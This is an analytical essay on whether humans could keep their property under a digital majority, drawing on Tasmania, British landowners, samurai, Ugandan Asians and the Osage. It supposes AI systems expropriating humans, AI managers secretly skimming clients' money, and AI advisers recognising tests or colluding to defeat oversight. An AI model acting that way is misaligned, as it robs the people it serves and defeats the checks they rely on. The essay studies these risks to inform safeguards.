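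Many of these peoples also lost a great deal. When Filan raises this, Assadi agrees that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational. His example is Thomas Jefferson's plan, which preceded Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees, to make Native American tribes adopt modern farming and give up perhaps nine tenths of their land. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose property in them. A human with barely enough to live on could not survive losing nine tenths of it, even if one with a large fortune could. Partial losses also need not frighten other owners. Governments already tax property, so a digital majority could raise taxes on idle land without anyone concluding that ownership had ended.

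The hardest case for Assadi's argument is Tasmania, which he considers the most plausible example of a conqueror gaining by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its small population had very simple tools and may have lost the ability to make fire, though this is disputed. British settlers arrived in 1803 and took the hunting grounds to graze sheep. After years of killing on both sides, the colonial government moved most of the survivors, around 200 people, to Flinders Island, where the majority died. Assadi calls the Tasmanians almost extinct, but many people in Tasmania today identify as their descendants.

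He gives three reasons why humans need not share the Tasmanians' fate. The gap in ability was enormous from the first meeting, the Tasmanians had no government to negotiate with, and the two peoples had never lived under one system of property. By the time AIs are that far ahead, he expects humans and AIs to have shared a legal system for decades.

The claim about negotiation is doubtful. George Augustus Robinson, whom the colony sent to bring in the survivors, bargained with them. In 1846 a group of them petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had kept their side of an agreement with the governor. They could make a deal but had no way to make the colony keep it.

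Seizing the island also did not noticeably weaken the settlers' own property rights. They continued to buy, sell and inherit the land, and their courts upheld these titles while ignoring the people who had lived there before. Property rights remained a focal point among the settlers but excluded everyone else, and Filan fears that AIs would arrange the same thing.

Assadi's case therefore rests on the shared legal system. This is a real difference from the settlers' case, because the settlers had never recognised Aboriginal ownership, so taking Aboriginal land broke no rule that other settlers relied on. But a shared legal system doesn't guarantee safety. Uganda's Asians lived under the same legal system as other Ugandans, and in 1972 the government expelled most of them and seized their property.

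### Supporting humans through taxes

Assadi's argument applies only to humans who own something. Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, extends the idea to people who would live on public payments. He estimates that roughly 20% of the income of Americans with six-figure incomes goes to old people. Few would give that much to a stranger voluntarily, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. AIs might support humans for the same reason, as long as the law let them work and the tax was far below 99%. Patel adds that AIs that left to build their own economy would at first grow more slowly than those that stayed and leased human factories and power plants.

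American pensioners can vote, however, and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old. A commenter on Patel's essay argues that humans would probably lose their political influence along with their economic role. The commenter can think of few or no groups that lost all economic power but kept political power, and points to the European aristocracy. Patel had observed that the US government still governs Apple, although nobody in 1780 foresaw such companies. The commenter answers that people still do most of the work, so the government still needs them as its power base. Digital minds that disliked paying for humans could try to change the tax lawfully, by campaigning or going to court. The historical claim needs more evidence, since the commenter names only one example, but the point about lawful change is sound even if that example is a poor one.

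### Present law and the A-corp

American lawmakers are moving away from Assadi's proposal. Idaho adopted the country's first law against AI personhood in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains that these laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. Since only a person or a legal body such as a company can own property, the laws also prevent an AI from owning it in its own name.

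The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Oklahoma's House had passed a similar bill 94 to 2, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. None of these laws and bills has an expiry date or requires legislators to revisit the question. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court.

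Ohio's bill expressly mentions property (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It would stop AIs from owning or controlling real estate, intellectual property and financial accounts, and from serving as company managers or directors (Landymore, *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage*).

Some sponsors of bills against AI personhood are mainly worried about blame. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the bill's author, Cody Maynard, says he wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for harms such as a car crash. A state could prevent that by making companies liable for what their AIs do, without deciding whether an AI may own property.

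Assadi's proposal also has a commercial problem, because a company has little reason to pay for training an AI that will keep its own wages. Assadi sees this as an advantage, since companies would have to build AIs that wanted to repay them and so would work harder on alignment, the problem of giving AIs the aims their makers intend. Filan objects that a company able to do this could make its AIs safe without giving them property. Assadi answers that even if the first AIs are loyal, the values of later generations will drift, and property rights would then protect humans. But an AI that gives away all its wages has no savings to defend, so the deterrent could develop only after loyalty had begun to fail. Assadi also mentions a compromise in which the developer keeps a share of the AI's earnings.

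*How to Count AIs* proposes a different compromise, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to be humans listed in a register. The managing AI would hold a secure digital key proving that it acted for the company, and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Ohio's bill would forbid A-corps because it bars AIs from managing companies.

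An A-corp would give AIs much less of a stake than Assadi wants. The human owners could reward the AIs by letting them spend some of the assets on the AIs' own aims, but they could also take out all the money and close the company. AIs that benefited from A-corps would have a reason to keep courts and contracts working. They would also have a reason to get rid of the human owners, who would own everything the AIs managed. Under Assadi's scheme, an AI that robbed humans would endanger its own property rights. The AIs managing an A-corp would not face that risk, because they would own none of its assets.

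### Dependence on a slow takeoff

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes able to do everything by itself. That AI would have nobody to coordinate with, no need for other owners to keep investing, and no reason to fear that its own property would be seized next. A small, tightly coordinated group of AIs that outgrew the rest of the economy would be almost as dangerous.

How likely that is depends partly on whether AIs can improve their own software faster and faster. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the same computers can run many more AI researchers, and slows down when r is below 1. Assadi thinks it is about as likely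 as not that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research. But AIs that improved this quickly would have no time to build many more chips and would have to generate all their own data, so he puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software at only 5% to 10%.

He also expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. His examples, such as AIs that solve olympiad problems but struggle to book a flight, describe the systems of late 2025, and these gaps may close quickly. Manual work could keep people employed for longer.

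Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% even if AIs and humans shared a legal system, and perhaps twice that if AIs had no property. By these guesses, property rights would remove only about half the risk. A slow takeoff would help only if AIs owned property during it. If the new state laws spread and stayed in force until AIs had surpassed humans, AIs would have no savings at stake in the system that protects human owners.

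## Three propertied minorities that lost power: British landowners, samurai and Ugandan Asians

Assadi argues that digital minds would not rob humans. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that humans would lose their dominant position even if nobody robbed them. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and ran most governments when the Industrial Revolution began, but mattered little a century or two later. British landowners are the closest test of that comparison. Japan's samurai and Uganda's Asians lost their property to governments, on much worse terms than British landowners.

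### Why owning today's capital may not be enough

Before the Industrial Revolution, most wealth was farmland, which earned a modest and predictable income. Factories and railways were riskier but could earn far more, and a man who started with one mill might end up richer than the local lord. Millidge expects digital minds to bring a similar change. The most valuable assets might be computing power, the minds themselves, or something that doesn't exist yet.

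Millidge doubts that any fund can let humans protect themselves by owning a little of everything. Funds that track a stock-market index hold large, established companies, while most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new ones. Nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley, let alone in the world. An ordinary saver may get closest through a pension fund that invests in venture-capital funds, but each layer of managers takes a cut. Some of the best businesses also need little outside money. Many early manufacturers borrowed enough for one factory and paid for the next out of its profits.

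Gains also go to whoever understands the new sectors. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a rent that left the tenant farmer very little. He knew much less about what a factory on the same field would earn. The manufacturer knew, paid slightly more than a farmer would, and kept the rest. Digital minds that rent land or borrow money from humans could do the same and invest what they keep. Millidge adds that shareholders have little control over managers even now, and would have less over managers who think faster than shareholders do.

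Even if digital minds keep only a small part of the gains on capital that humans own, the losses compound. Suppose humans start with all the wealth, and digital minds keep half of these gains each time the economy doubles. Human wealth then grows by only half with each doubling. After ten doublings, the economy is 1,024 times as large, human wealth is 58 times as large, and the human share has fallen to less than 6%. Whether these humans are rich depends on what they need to buy. If the price of food has stayed level, they can afford 58 times as much of it. If the prices of land and energy have risen in line with the economy, they can afford only about 6% as much of them as before. Millidge expects most humans in this situation to live better than people do now, although they would no longer be in charge.

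One objection is that the people who overtook the aristocrats had wages and profits to save, while copying could leave digital minds with nothing to invest. Another is that humans may have loyal AI managers, as if the aristocrats had employed devoted industrialists. Both objections are reasonable as long as humans control the digital minds. They are weaker if digital minds can keep what they earn, which is what Assadi proposes.

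Some noble families are still very rich, but looking only at today's titled families leaves out those that didn't survive. Nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and revolutions in France, Russia and elsewhere killed, exiled or impoverished many of them. A fairer test is to follow one country's landowners as a group.

### British landowners, 1870 to 1945

Fewer than 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the United Kingdom's land in the 1870s, according to a government survey. They also filled the House of Lords, which could reject any bill, and much of the House of Commons.

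Railways and steamships then brought cheap grain from North America. The price of wheat fell from about 57 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in 1877 to about 23 shillings in 1894, and English farm rents fell by roughly 25%, and by more in the grain-growing east. Germany and France put tariffs on imported grain. Britain had given many urban workers the vote in 1867, and its governments kept bread cheap by not imposing such tariffs.

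The statistician Robert Giffen's estimates imply that farmland made up about 23% of the country's wealth in 1875 and 17% in 1885. Josiah Stamp's estimate for 1914 puts it below 10%. Part of this fall came from landowners' losses, but much of it came from the growth of other forms of wealth, as Millidge's argument would predict.

In 1894 the British government introduced an estate duty that took 8% of the largest fortunes at death. The top rate rose to 40% in 1919 and 50% in 1930. A family that paid the top rates on deaths in 1920 and 1935 would have kept 30% of its fortune, unless it paid the duty out of income or gave property away early enough to avoid it.

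The landowners' veto in Parliament didn't last either. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land values. The government won two elections in 1910, and the king promised to create several hundred new lords if the existing ones blocked a bill to limit their veto. They gave way, and the Parliament Act 1911 left them able to delay most bills for two years and money bills for one month. A veto gives little protection if the other side can create as many voters as it needs, as digital minds could by copying themselves. The land taxes raised little money, and Parliament repealed them in 1920.

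Irish landlords faced more hostile tenants but got better terms. After decades of rent strikes and violence, the government used the Wyndham Act of 1903 to lend tenants the money to buy their farms and pay a 12% bonus to landlords who sold. The share of Irish farmers who owned their land rose from about 3% in 1870 to 97% by 1929. Landlords who sold under the 1903 Act were paid in cash by a Parliament where they still had a full veto. When the government of independent Ireland stopped passing the farmers' repayments on to London in 1932, the British Treasury bore the loss. Landlords who had waited to sell did worse. Arsonists burned more than 200 of the landlords' great houses between 1920 and 1923, and in 1923 the new Irish state forced the remaining landlords to sell in exchange for bonds.

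In England and Wales, many owners sold to their tenants after the First World War. The share of farmland owned by the farmers who worked it rose from about 11% in 1914 to 37% by 1927. A seller who moved from land earning 3% into bonds paying 5% would have raised their income but taken on new risks. The Duke of Bedford sold his Covent Garden estate in London and reportedly put much of the money into Russian government bonds, which the Bolsheviks refused to honour. The Grosvenor family kept its land in Mayfair and Belgravia, where London's growth raised rents, and remains one of the richest families in Britain. It had owned that land since 1677, so its success owed more to luck than to foresight.

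Estates of more than 1,000 acres covered slightly over half of England in the 1870s. Guy Shrubsole, in his 2019 book *Who Owns England?*, estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30%. As a class they lost control of the country and most of their share of its wealth, so Millidge is right about their relative decline. But those who point to rich dukes are also right that few landowners became poor.

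British landowners had a long time to adjust. Between 1870 and 1945, Britain's economy grew to about three and a half times its size, slightly less than two doublings. In Hanson's forecast, two doublings take two months. The new rich also married into landed families and bought country houses, which gave them reasons to protect property. Digital minds might have no such ties to humans.

### The samurai and their bonds

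Japan's samurai depended on payments from the state, which makes them closer to Moravec's pensioners than to landowners. They were hereditary warriors and officials, about 5% of the population, and most lived on rice stipends that their lords paid to them and their heirs. A new central government took power in 1868, abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and took over the stipends. In 1873 it created a conscript army and no longer needed a warrior class. Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* reports that the stipends still consumed between a quarter and a third of government spending.

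The government ended the samurai stipends in stages, which Nakamura traces in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*. By 1871, reforms had cut them by 38%, and the retainers of the defeated shogun had lost about four fifths of theirs. The government then taxed what remained and offered lump sums to anyone who would give up a stipend. In September 1875 it began paying in cash instead of rice. In August 1876 it ordered everyone still receiving a stipend to exchange it for government bonds worth five to fourteen years of payments.

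The holders of the largest stipends lost the greatest share of their income, up to 65% on Nakamura's figures and 75% on Basco and Tang's. But the 519 people at the top, mostly former lords, received bonds worth 60,527 yen on average and could still live well on the interest. More than 260,000 of the roughly 313,000 recipients got bonds averaging 415 yen, which paid about 29 yen a year. A poor family needed at least 100 yen a year, and a labourer's daily wage was three times the daily income from these bonds. Nakamura concludes that the government in effect cancelled more than 60% of the pre-reform stipends, after adjusting for inflation.

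Samurai in several regions rebelled. The largest revolt began in Kagoshima in 1877 under Saigō Takamori, who had enthusiastically supported an earlier plan to abolish the stipends while he was a leading member of the government. The conscript army defeated him within the year. To pay for the war, the government printed 27 million yen in new notes and borrowed 15 million from the Fifteenth National Bank (Shindo 1954, *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era*). Former lords, the richest of those who had lost stipends, had just set up that bank with their bonds as its capital, so they helped pay for the defeat of the poorer samurai.

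The new notes caused inflation that cut the value of the bonds. Rice cost 5.16 yen a koku (about 180 litres) in 1877 and 10.49 yen in 1881. A year's interest on an average small bond would have bought 5.6 koku in 1877 but only 2.8 in 1881. Other prices rose less, and Shindo's index for Tokyo shows an increase of 36%. If the government had still been paying the samurai in rice, they would have lost nothing when its price doubled. By 1884 a new finance minister had withdrawn enough notes to bring rice back to 5.37 yen, which helped samurai who still held their bonds but not those who had sold them at a discount.

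Some samurai tried to move into the new economy. Samurai and nobles supplied 76% of the capital of Japan's national banks in 1879, according to Basco and Tang. Nakamura gives this figure less weight, because a large part of the capital came from the former lords and fewer than one samurai in ten ever owned bank shares. Samurai holdings fell from 31% of the shares at the end of 1880 to 23% five years later, while merchants and moneylenders took over the management of many banks. Millidge describes this kind of leak, in which people who understand a new business gain at the expense of those who only put money into it.

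When the same government dealt with the debts of the old domains, it paid foreign lenders 3.45 million of the 4 million yen they were owed, in cash. It quietly let the domains repay farmers who had paid taxes in advance, because it feared the farmers would otherwise take up arms. Osaka's moneylenders, who posed no such threat, received low-value bonds or nothing, and many went bankrupt. Nakamura estimates that the government in effect cancelled about 80% of the domains' domestic debts.

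### The expulsion from Uganda

Uganda's Asians, unlike the samurai, still did work the country needed. Most descended from migrants from British India. They made up about 1% of the population, ran most of the country's trade and much of its industry, and earned perhaps a fifth of national income. On 4 August 1972, Idi Amin, a general who had seized power the previous year, announced that Asians with foreign citizenship had ninety days to leave. Many who considered themselves Ugandan citizens also had to leave after officials rejected their papers.

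Estimates of Uganda's Asian population at the time range from about 50,000 to 80,000. Only a few thousand stayed. Britain took in about 28,000, and Canada, India and other countries accepted most of the rest. Each family could take roughly £50 in cash. The government handed out more than 5,600 firms, farms and estates, many of them to soldiers and other supporters of Amin.

Many of the new owners sold the stock and lacked the suppliers, credit or experience to replace it. Manufacturing output fell from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979. The expulsion was one of several causes, since Amin also seized British companies, murdered many skilled Ugandans and fought a war with Tanzania. But it removed many of the people who knew how to run the country's businesses, and shortages of basic goods soon followed.

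The damage did not deter Amin, because he and his supporters didn't bear most of it. About ten million Ugandans shared the harm from emptier shops and lost jobs, while a soldier who was given a shop was better off even if it earned half as much as before. The expulsion was also popular with many Africans, who resented the advantages Asians had under British rule. Assadi assumes that those who seize property will suffer from the fear they cause, but a small group that controls the army can take the gains while others suffer the consequences. Zimbabwe's government likewise took most white-owned farms after 2000, although those farms produced many of the country's exports.

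Tanzania's army drove Amin from power in 1979, after he invaded the country. A later government passed a law in 1982 to return the property, and invited back two Asian families, the Madhvanis and the Mehtas, to restart their sugar works. Most other owners had to wait until the 1990s, when President Museveni wanted foreign investment and international lenders pressed him to settle the claims. Several thousand properties went back to their owners, often in bad repair. The Asians' skills had not prevented the seizure, but they gave a poorer Uganda a reason to reverse it. A digital majority that could run such businesses itself would not have that reason to return human property.

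### Usefulness, compensation and cost

| | British landowners | Samurai | Ugandan Asians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were they useful to those who took their place? | Little as landlords, more as investors and officers | Little as warriors, though some became officials, teachers and police | Very |
| What compensation did they get? | Cash and a bonus for many Irish estates, nothing for lower rents or death duties | Bonds worth less than half of the old stipends | Nothing at first, then some property after ten to twenty-five years |
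| What did it cost those responsible? | Little | A short civil war and four years of inflation | Great harm to the country, but little to Amin personally |

Ugandan Asians were the most useful of the three groups and were treated the worst. Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade would lead us to expect the opposite, but Uganda's government was unusually reckless, and three cases cannot establish a rule.

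Compensation seems to have depended more on what each group could do to the government at the time of the settlement. Irish landlords could still block laws in 1903. Samurai had weapons but were divided, and the government already had a better army. Ugandan Asians had no soldiers and no votes that counted. Japan's treatment of the domains' creditors is better evidence for this pattern than a comparison between countries, because one government was settling similar debts at about the same time. If humans want to be well compensated for giving up power, they should probably negotiate while they can still refuse. They should also ask for assets they can use or sell elsewhere, since samurai who accepted fixed payments still depended on the government that had just cut their income.

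Many of Uganda's Asians rebuilt their businesses in Britain and Canada, where their skills were in demand. Humans who lost their property to a digital majority would have nowhere to go if digital minds were the majority everywhere, and might have no skills that anyone would pay for.

### How rich families recover

The best evidence on whether families recover from such losses comes from the American South. Before the Civil War, about half of the region's recorded wealth was enslaved people, whom slaveholders counted as property. Emancipation eliminated that wealth, and slaveholders outside Washington, D.C., got no compensation.

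In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) used census records to compare white Southern families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. They identified likely slaveholders partly by surname. By 1870, slaveholders had about 38% less wealth than neighbours who had been equally rich in 1860 but owned no slaves. The published version (2021) reports that the sons had almost entirely closed this gap by 1900 and the grandsons had closed it completely by 1940. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the result for sons relies on estimates from their occupations and where they lived.

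This was a recovery relative to other white Southerners, and the whole region had become poorer. Even Southerners who had probably owned no slaves held at least 50% less wealth by 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the Southern fathers' losses persisted among their sons in 1900, and a tenth among their grandsons in 1940.

Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited talent or skill in managing workers explains the recovery, because slaveholders' sons caught up in cities as well as on cotton land, and on small holdings as well as large ones. Marriage seems to have mattered more. The sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less, and these connections could help them find capital and office jobs. Most families had also kept their land. Former slaveholders regained enough political influence to help pass laws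 that gave landlords first claim on tenants' crops and made it harder for Black workers to leave.

Humans who lost their wealth to digital minds would still have relatives and friends, but those people would probably have lost their wealth too. A well-connected son in 1880 could get a job in a bank or a cotton mill because businesses needed people to run them. If digital minds did all such work, a human family could recover only if it had kept some property.

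People could also lose wealth through emancipation, as Southern slaveholders did. If humans' wealth consisted largely of digital minds, or of shares in companies that owned them, a law freeing those minds would wipe out much of it, however good the moral case for the law. Owners who also held land, as most of the slaveholders did, would still have some wealth.

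## The Osage: wealth placed in the hands of guardians

The Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, were among the richest people in the world around 1920 because they owned the oil under their land. Unlike the samurai and the Ugandan Asians, most of them kept legal title to their main asset. They still lost much of the income because courts put other people in charge of it, and some were killed by people who stood to inherit from them.

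### Equal shares in the oil

The Osage had bought their reservation, so the law that broke up most other reservations into private plots did not apply to them. Officials who wanted to make the area part of a new state needed the tribe's agreement, and Chief James Bigheart used this to negotiate. According to the Osage Nation, other tribes had to accept 160 acres a person and sell the rest. The Osage divided nearly all their land among themselves, about 657 acres each, and kept the minerals beneath it as the tribe's common property.

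Under a 1906 act of the U.S. Congress, the federal government held the oil royalties in trust and paid them out quarterly in equal shares to everyone on the tribal roll. The roll eventually had 2,229 names, and each person's share became known as a headright. The journalist Vincent Schilling notes that an owner could leave a headright to heirs but could not sell it.

Each headright paid $221 in 1915 and $12,400 in 1923, according to Famous Trials' *The Osage Reign of Terror Murder Trials*. The 1923 payment would be roughly $200,000 in today's money. The Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* puts the whole tribe's payments that year at $27 million, while Christopher Klein, citing the writer David Grann, puts them at $30 million. The lower figure fits better, since 2,229 headrights at $12,400 each come to $27.6 million.

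### Owners whom the law called incompetent

The 1906 act let adults apply for a certificate of competency, which the Secretary of the Interior could issue to those he judged able to manage their own affairs. In practice, ancestry mattered a great deal. Full-blooded Osage in particular often had white guardians who controlled their money (Library of Congress, 2021).

Another act of the U.S. Congress (1921) made guardianships more valuable. An adult without a certificate received $1,000 a quarter, and the government invested the rest of their income in bonds or bank deposits. But if the adult had a legal guardian, the income went to the guardian. At the 1923 rate, an Osage woman with neither a certificate nor a guardian would have received $4,000 in cash and had up to $8,400 invested in her name. If she had a guardian, he could have controlled the full $12,400.

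County courts in Oklahoma appointed the guardians and approved their spending. Many guardians were local lawyers and businessmen, and the judges needed their neighbours' votes. *Wright v. Lamb* (Lydick, 1924), an Oklahoma court judgment, describes a guardian who reported spending $4,885.97 in seven months on behalf of a woman named Mary Pryor. The guardian may have spent all of it honestly, but the one official whose job was to check, the federal superintendent responsible for the Osage, did not come to the hearing to contest the report, and the county court approved it.

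### Where the money went

Much of the money disappeared through ordinary-looking fees, purchases and loans. A guardian charged about $1,200 a year on average. Some guardians who kept shops charged their wards three or four times the usual price, and others took commissions from car dealers for sending them wards. Guardians also lent wards' money to friends who could offer little security. A trading post in the town of Hominy charged Osage customers separate, inflated prices, according to the legal publisher HeinOnline. Some wards received so little to live on that they had to borrow from their own guardians. According to the Osage Nation, they then had to give up property worth far more than the debt.

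Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband, had an income of at least $15,000 a year. The Dakota writer Zitkala-Sa attended a hearing in her case in November 1923. By her account, the guardian told Roberts she had no money and gave her $1.50 or $2.50 at a time, calling it a personal loan. He took her car and furniture, and placed a newspaper notice warning people not to give her credit. Her baby fell ill and died without proper food or medical care. Roberts's lawyer, a former congressman, asked the court to remove the guardian. The court dismissed the case within half an hour. Local people said the judge owed his post to the guardian's lawyer.

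The usual estimate is that guardians had taken at least $8 million by the end of 1924. Schilling credits this figure to the Indian Rights Association, a reform group, but others credit a government study. The government study seems the likelier source, because the Indian Rights Association's *Oklahoma's poor rich Indians* (1924) is mainly about five other tribes. The sum comes to about $13,000 for each of some 600 guardians, roughly what one headright paid in a year. The estimate probably leaves out overcharging, which would look like normal spending in the accounts. The figure is hard to check because the official guardianship records are under seal in the county courthouse, as BNN Bloomberg's *In Trust Episode 4* reports.

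Some guardians were honest. In 1941 the federal government sued three brothers named Drummond over their handling of the affairs of Myron Bangs, one of at least ten Osage in their charge. The judge found that they had been helping him by shielding his family's land from a man who had married his mother months before she died. This account comes from a Bloomberg investigation reposted by NASGA (2022), a group that campaigns against guardian abuse. But an orphan like Bangs had no say in whether the court appointed an honest guardian or one who would steal from him.

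### Killing for headrights

Since outsiders could not buy headrights, they had a motive to inherit them. The American Bar Association notes that non-Indians could inherit headrights. If a white man married an Osage woman and she died, Oklahoma's ordinary inheritance law applied to her share.

Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, was married to Ernest Burkhart, the nephew of the powerful white rancher William Hale. In 1921 a gunman killed her sister Anna Brown, and their mother died two months later. In 1923 a bomb killed another sister and that sister's husband. These deaths moved headrights towards Mollie, and Ernest could expect to inherit from her. He was also the registered guardian of their children, according to the National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders*.

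The Department of Justice counted two dozen Osage who died in suspicious circumstances shortly before the FBI began its investigation. The true number of murders is uncertain and may well be higher, because doctors and detectives attributed deaths to suicide or alcohol poisoning without considering murder, as the National Archives' *Terror on the Osage Reservation* explains. Schilling believes that scores of killings went unprosecuted. He cites the journalist Dennis McAuliffe, who calculated that the Osage died at more than one and a half times the national rate between 1907 and 1923.

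Among 2,229 people, that means some 250 more deaths than the national rate of roughly 14 per thousand a year would predict. But Native Americans died younger than other Americans, often of tuberculosis, so this excess is not a count of murders. The website Project 1492 reports that the killings may number in the hundreds, but it does not name the scholars who think so. The best-supported figure is two dozen suspicious deaths, and hundreds of murders are possible but unproven.

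### Remedies that came late

The tribal council asked Washington for help, and federal agents arrested Hale and Burkhart in 1926. Burkhart pleaded guilty that year. After a successful appeal and a retrial, a jury convicted Hale in 1929 of murdering Henry Roan, an Osage man whose life he had insured for $25,000. The federal government could try that case because Roan had died on land that its Osage owner was still not allowed to sell, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1926 that such land remained under federal jurisdiction. If the owner had been free to sell the land and had sold it to a settler, the case would probably have gone to the local courts.

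By then an act of the U.S. Congress (1925) had tightened the rules on guardians and heirs. Guardians had thirty days to account for the money they had received and return anything above $4,000 a year for each adult. Any new spending needed written approval from both the court and the federal superintendent. Convicted killers could no longer inherit from their Osage victims, and only heirs of Indian blood could inherit restricted property from Osage of half or more Indian ancestry.

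This came four years after Congress had directed the income to guardians, and after most of the best-known killings. The rule on ancestry exempted existing marriages, so it would not have stopped Ernest Burkhart from inheriting if Mollie had died while they were married. She survived, and ended his claim by divorcing him after his conviction. The rule against killers applied only after a conviction, so a murderer whom nobody prosecuted could still inherit from his victim. The government sued about two dozen guardians, all of whom settled out of court.

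The 1925 act gave more control to the Department of the Interior, which also managed the money poorly. The Osage sued over their trust funds in 1999, after finding that six years of federal records were missing, as Shaw Duty reports in the Osage News. In 2011 the government agreed to pay $380 million, or about $170,000 per headright before costs. The Department of the Interior's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement* describes this as compensation for claims about the government's own management, so it did not repay what private guardians had stolen. The department also agreed to send the tribe regular account statements and audit information, more than a century after Congress set up the trust.

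### Shares that nobody can sell

The ban on selling headrights still protected a large part of the wealth. Osage who had certificates could sell most of their land, and many did so without knowing what it was worth. A swindler who got a signature on a deed could own a farm for good, but one who controlled a headright could usually take only the payments that arrived while he was in charge, so removing him saved all the later ones. Headrights still pay their owners today, and HeinOnline gives a recent annual figure of $15,790.

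Despite this protection, some Osage lost headrights through fraud, and other headrights passed to non-Osage heirs. Outsiders now own perhaps a quarter of all headrights. In 2021 the Osage Minerals Council voted to ask Congress to let those owners give or sell their headrights back, according to Osage Culture.

People who expect a digital majority could do the same by giving every human a share of the economy that nobody can sell or borrow against. Then digital minds that bargain better than humans could not buy the shares cheaply. But the shares should cover more than one industry. Headrights depended on oil, and Millidge's warning about old capital applies even more to capital that its owner cannot exchange for something newer.

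Inheritance needs a different rule too. If each share returned to a common pool at death, a killer would gain almost nothing, although children would depend on the pool rather than on their parents' shares.

A ban on sales also lasts only as long as lawmakers keep it. The 1906 act reserved the minerals to the tribe for 25 years, after which they would have gone to whoever owned the land above, by then often a settler. In 1921 Congress extended the tribe's mineral rights to 1946, and it later made them permanent.

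### Managers whom owners cannot judge or dismiss

An owner who cannot judge a manager's work or dismiss the manager has to rely on the manager's honesty or on a court. Martha Roberts knew that her guardian was robbing her, but she could not get the court to act. Humans who needed digital minds to manage their investments might not notice if those minds stole from them.

Suppose an AI manager earns 30% a year on a woman's savings and secretly keeps five percentage points of it. She sees her wealth grow by 25% a year and has no obvious reason to complain. But if her costs are $20,000 in the first year and rise by 20% a year, the theft doubles the savings she needs to cover them forever, from $200,000 to $400,000. Any losses from trading against faster investors would raise that amount further.

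The main counter-argument, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on, is that humans could have loyal AI advisers. The Osage had few people to turn to, because many of the lawyers and bankers around them were guardians or did business with guardians. An AI adviser need not have a business or friends that would profit from its client's money. It could read every transaction as the manager made it, and might be cheap enough for everyone to have one. If engineers can reliably make an AI care about its client's interests, the client would not need to understand finance to be safe.

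However, a client who cannot judge an adviser's advice will find it hard to know whether the adviser is loyal. The company that trained it might also sell investments, giving the company the same conflict of interest as a guardian who sold groceries to his ward. Asking a second copy of the same AI would not help much, since it would have the same faults. Humans could get advice from rival companies' AIs and test those AIs on questions whose answers the humans already know. They could also let advisers inspect accounts but not move money. AIs that recognised the tests or colluded could still get around these safeguards, but theft would be harder than it was in Osage County.

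Loyal advice also has to lead to action. Roberts had a lawyer who took her side and understood what was wrong, but the court still refused to help her. Humans would need a way to dismiss a manager themselves, for example by holding the only keys that can move their assets. They would also need courts that enforce the dismissal if the manager resists. The Osage could eventually bypass Oklahoma's judges by appealing to the federal government, but humans would have no such recourse if digital minds controlled every level of the courts.

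## Fast traders and slow investors

Humans could also lose wealth to digital minds through trades that they or their fund managers freely agree to. Stock markets offer evidence about this, because fast computers have traded there against slower computers and people for decades. A trader can profit at another's expense by being faster or by knowing more, and small investors today lose far more to better-informed traders than to faster ones.

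### Racing to reach an old price

Suppose a dealer's computer offers to sell shares in a fund at $100.01 and to buy them at $99.99. The dealer earns two cents a share when one customer buys and another sells. Then the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and the fund's shares are now worth $100.10. The offer to sell at $100.01 is stale. The dealer sends a message to cancel it, while several fast traders send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a fast trader's order arrives before the cancellation, that trader gains nine cents a share at the dealer's expense.

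The traders in this race all have the same news, so the fastest one wins. Dealers who expect to lose some races set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares futures on the S&P 500 share index in Chicago with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical opportunity to profit from a difference between the two prices lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each opportunity hardly changed. Traders were paying for ever faster connections to compete for the same profits, about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

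Such races are harder to measure across a whole market because ordinary exchange records leave out orders that arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoided this problem by using data that a British regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained all 2.2 billion messages about shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The paper counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

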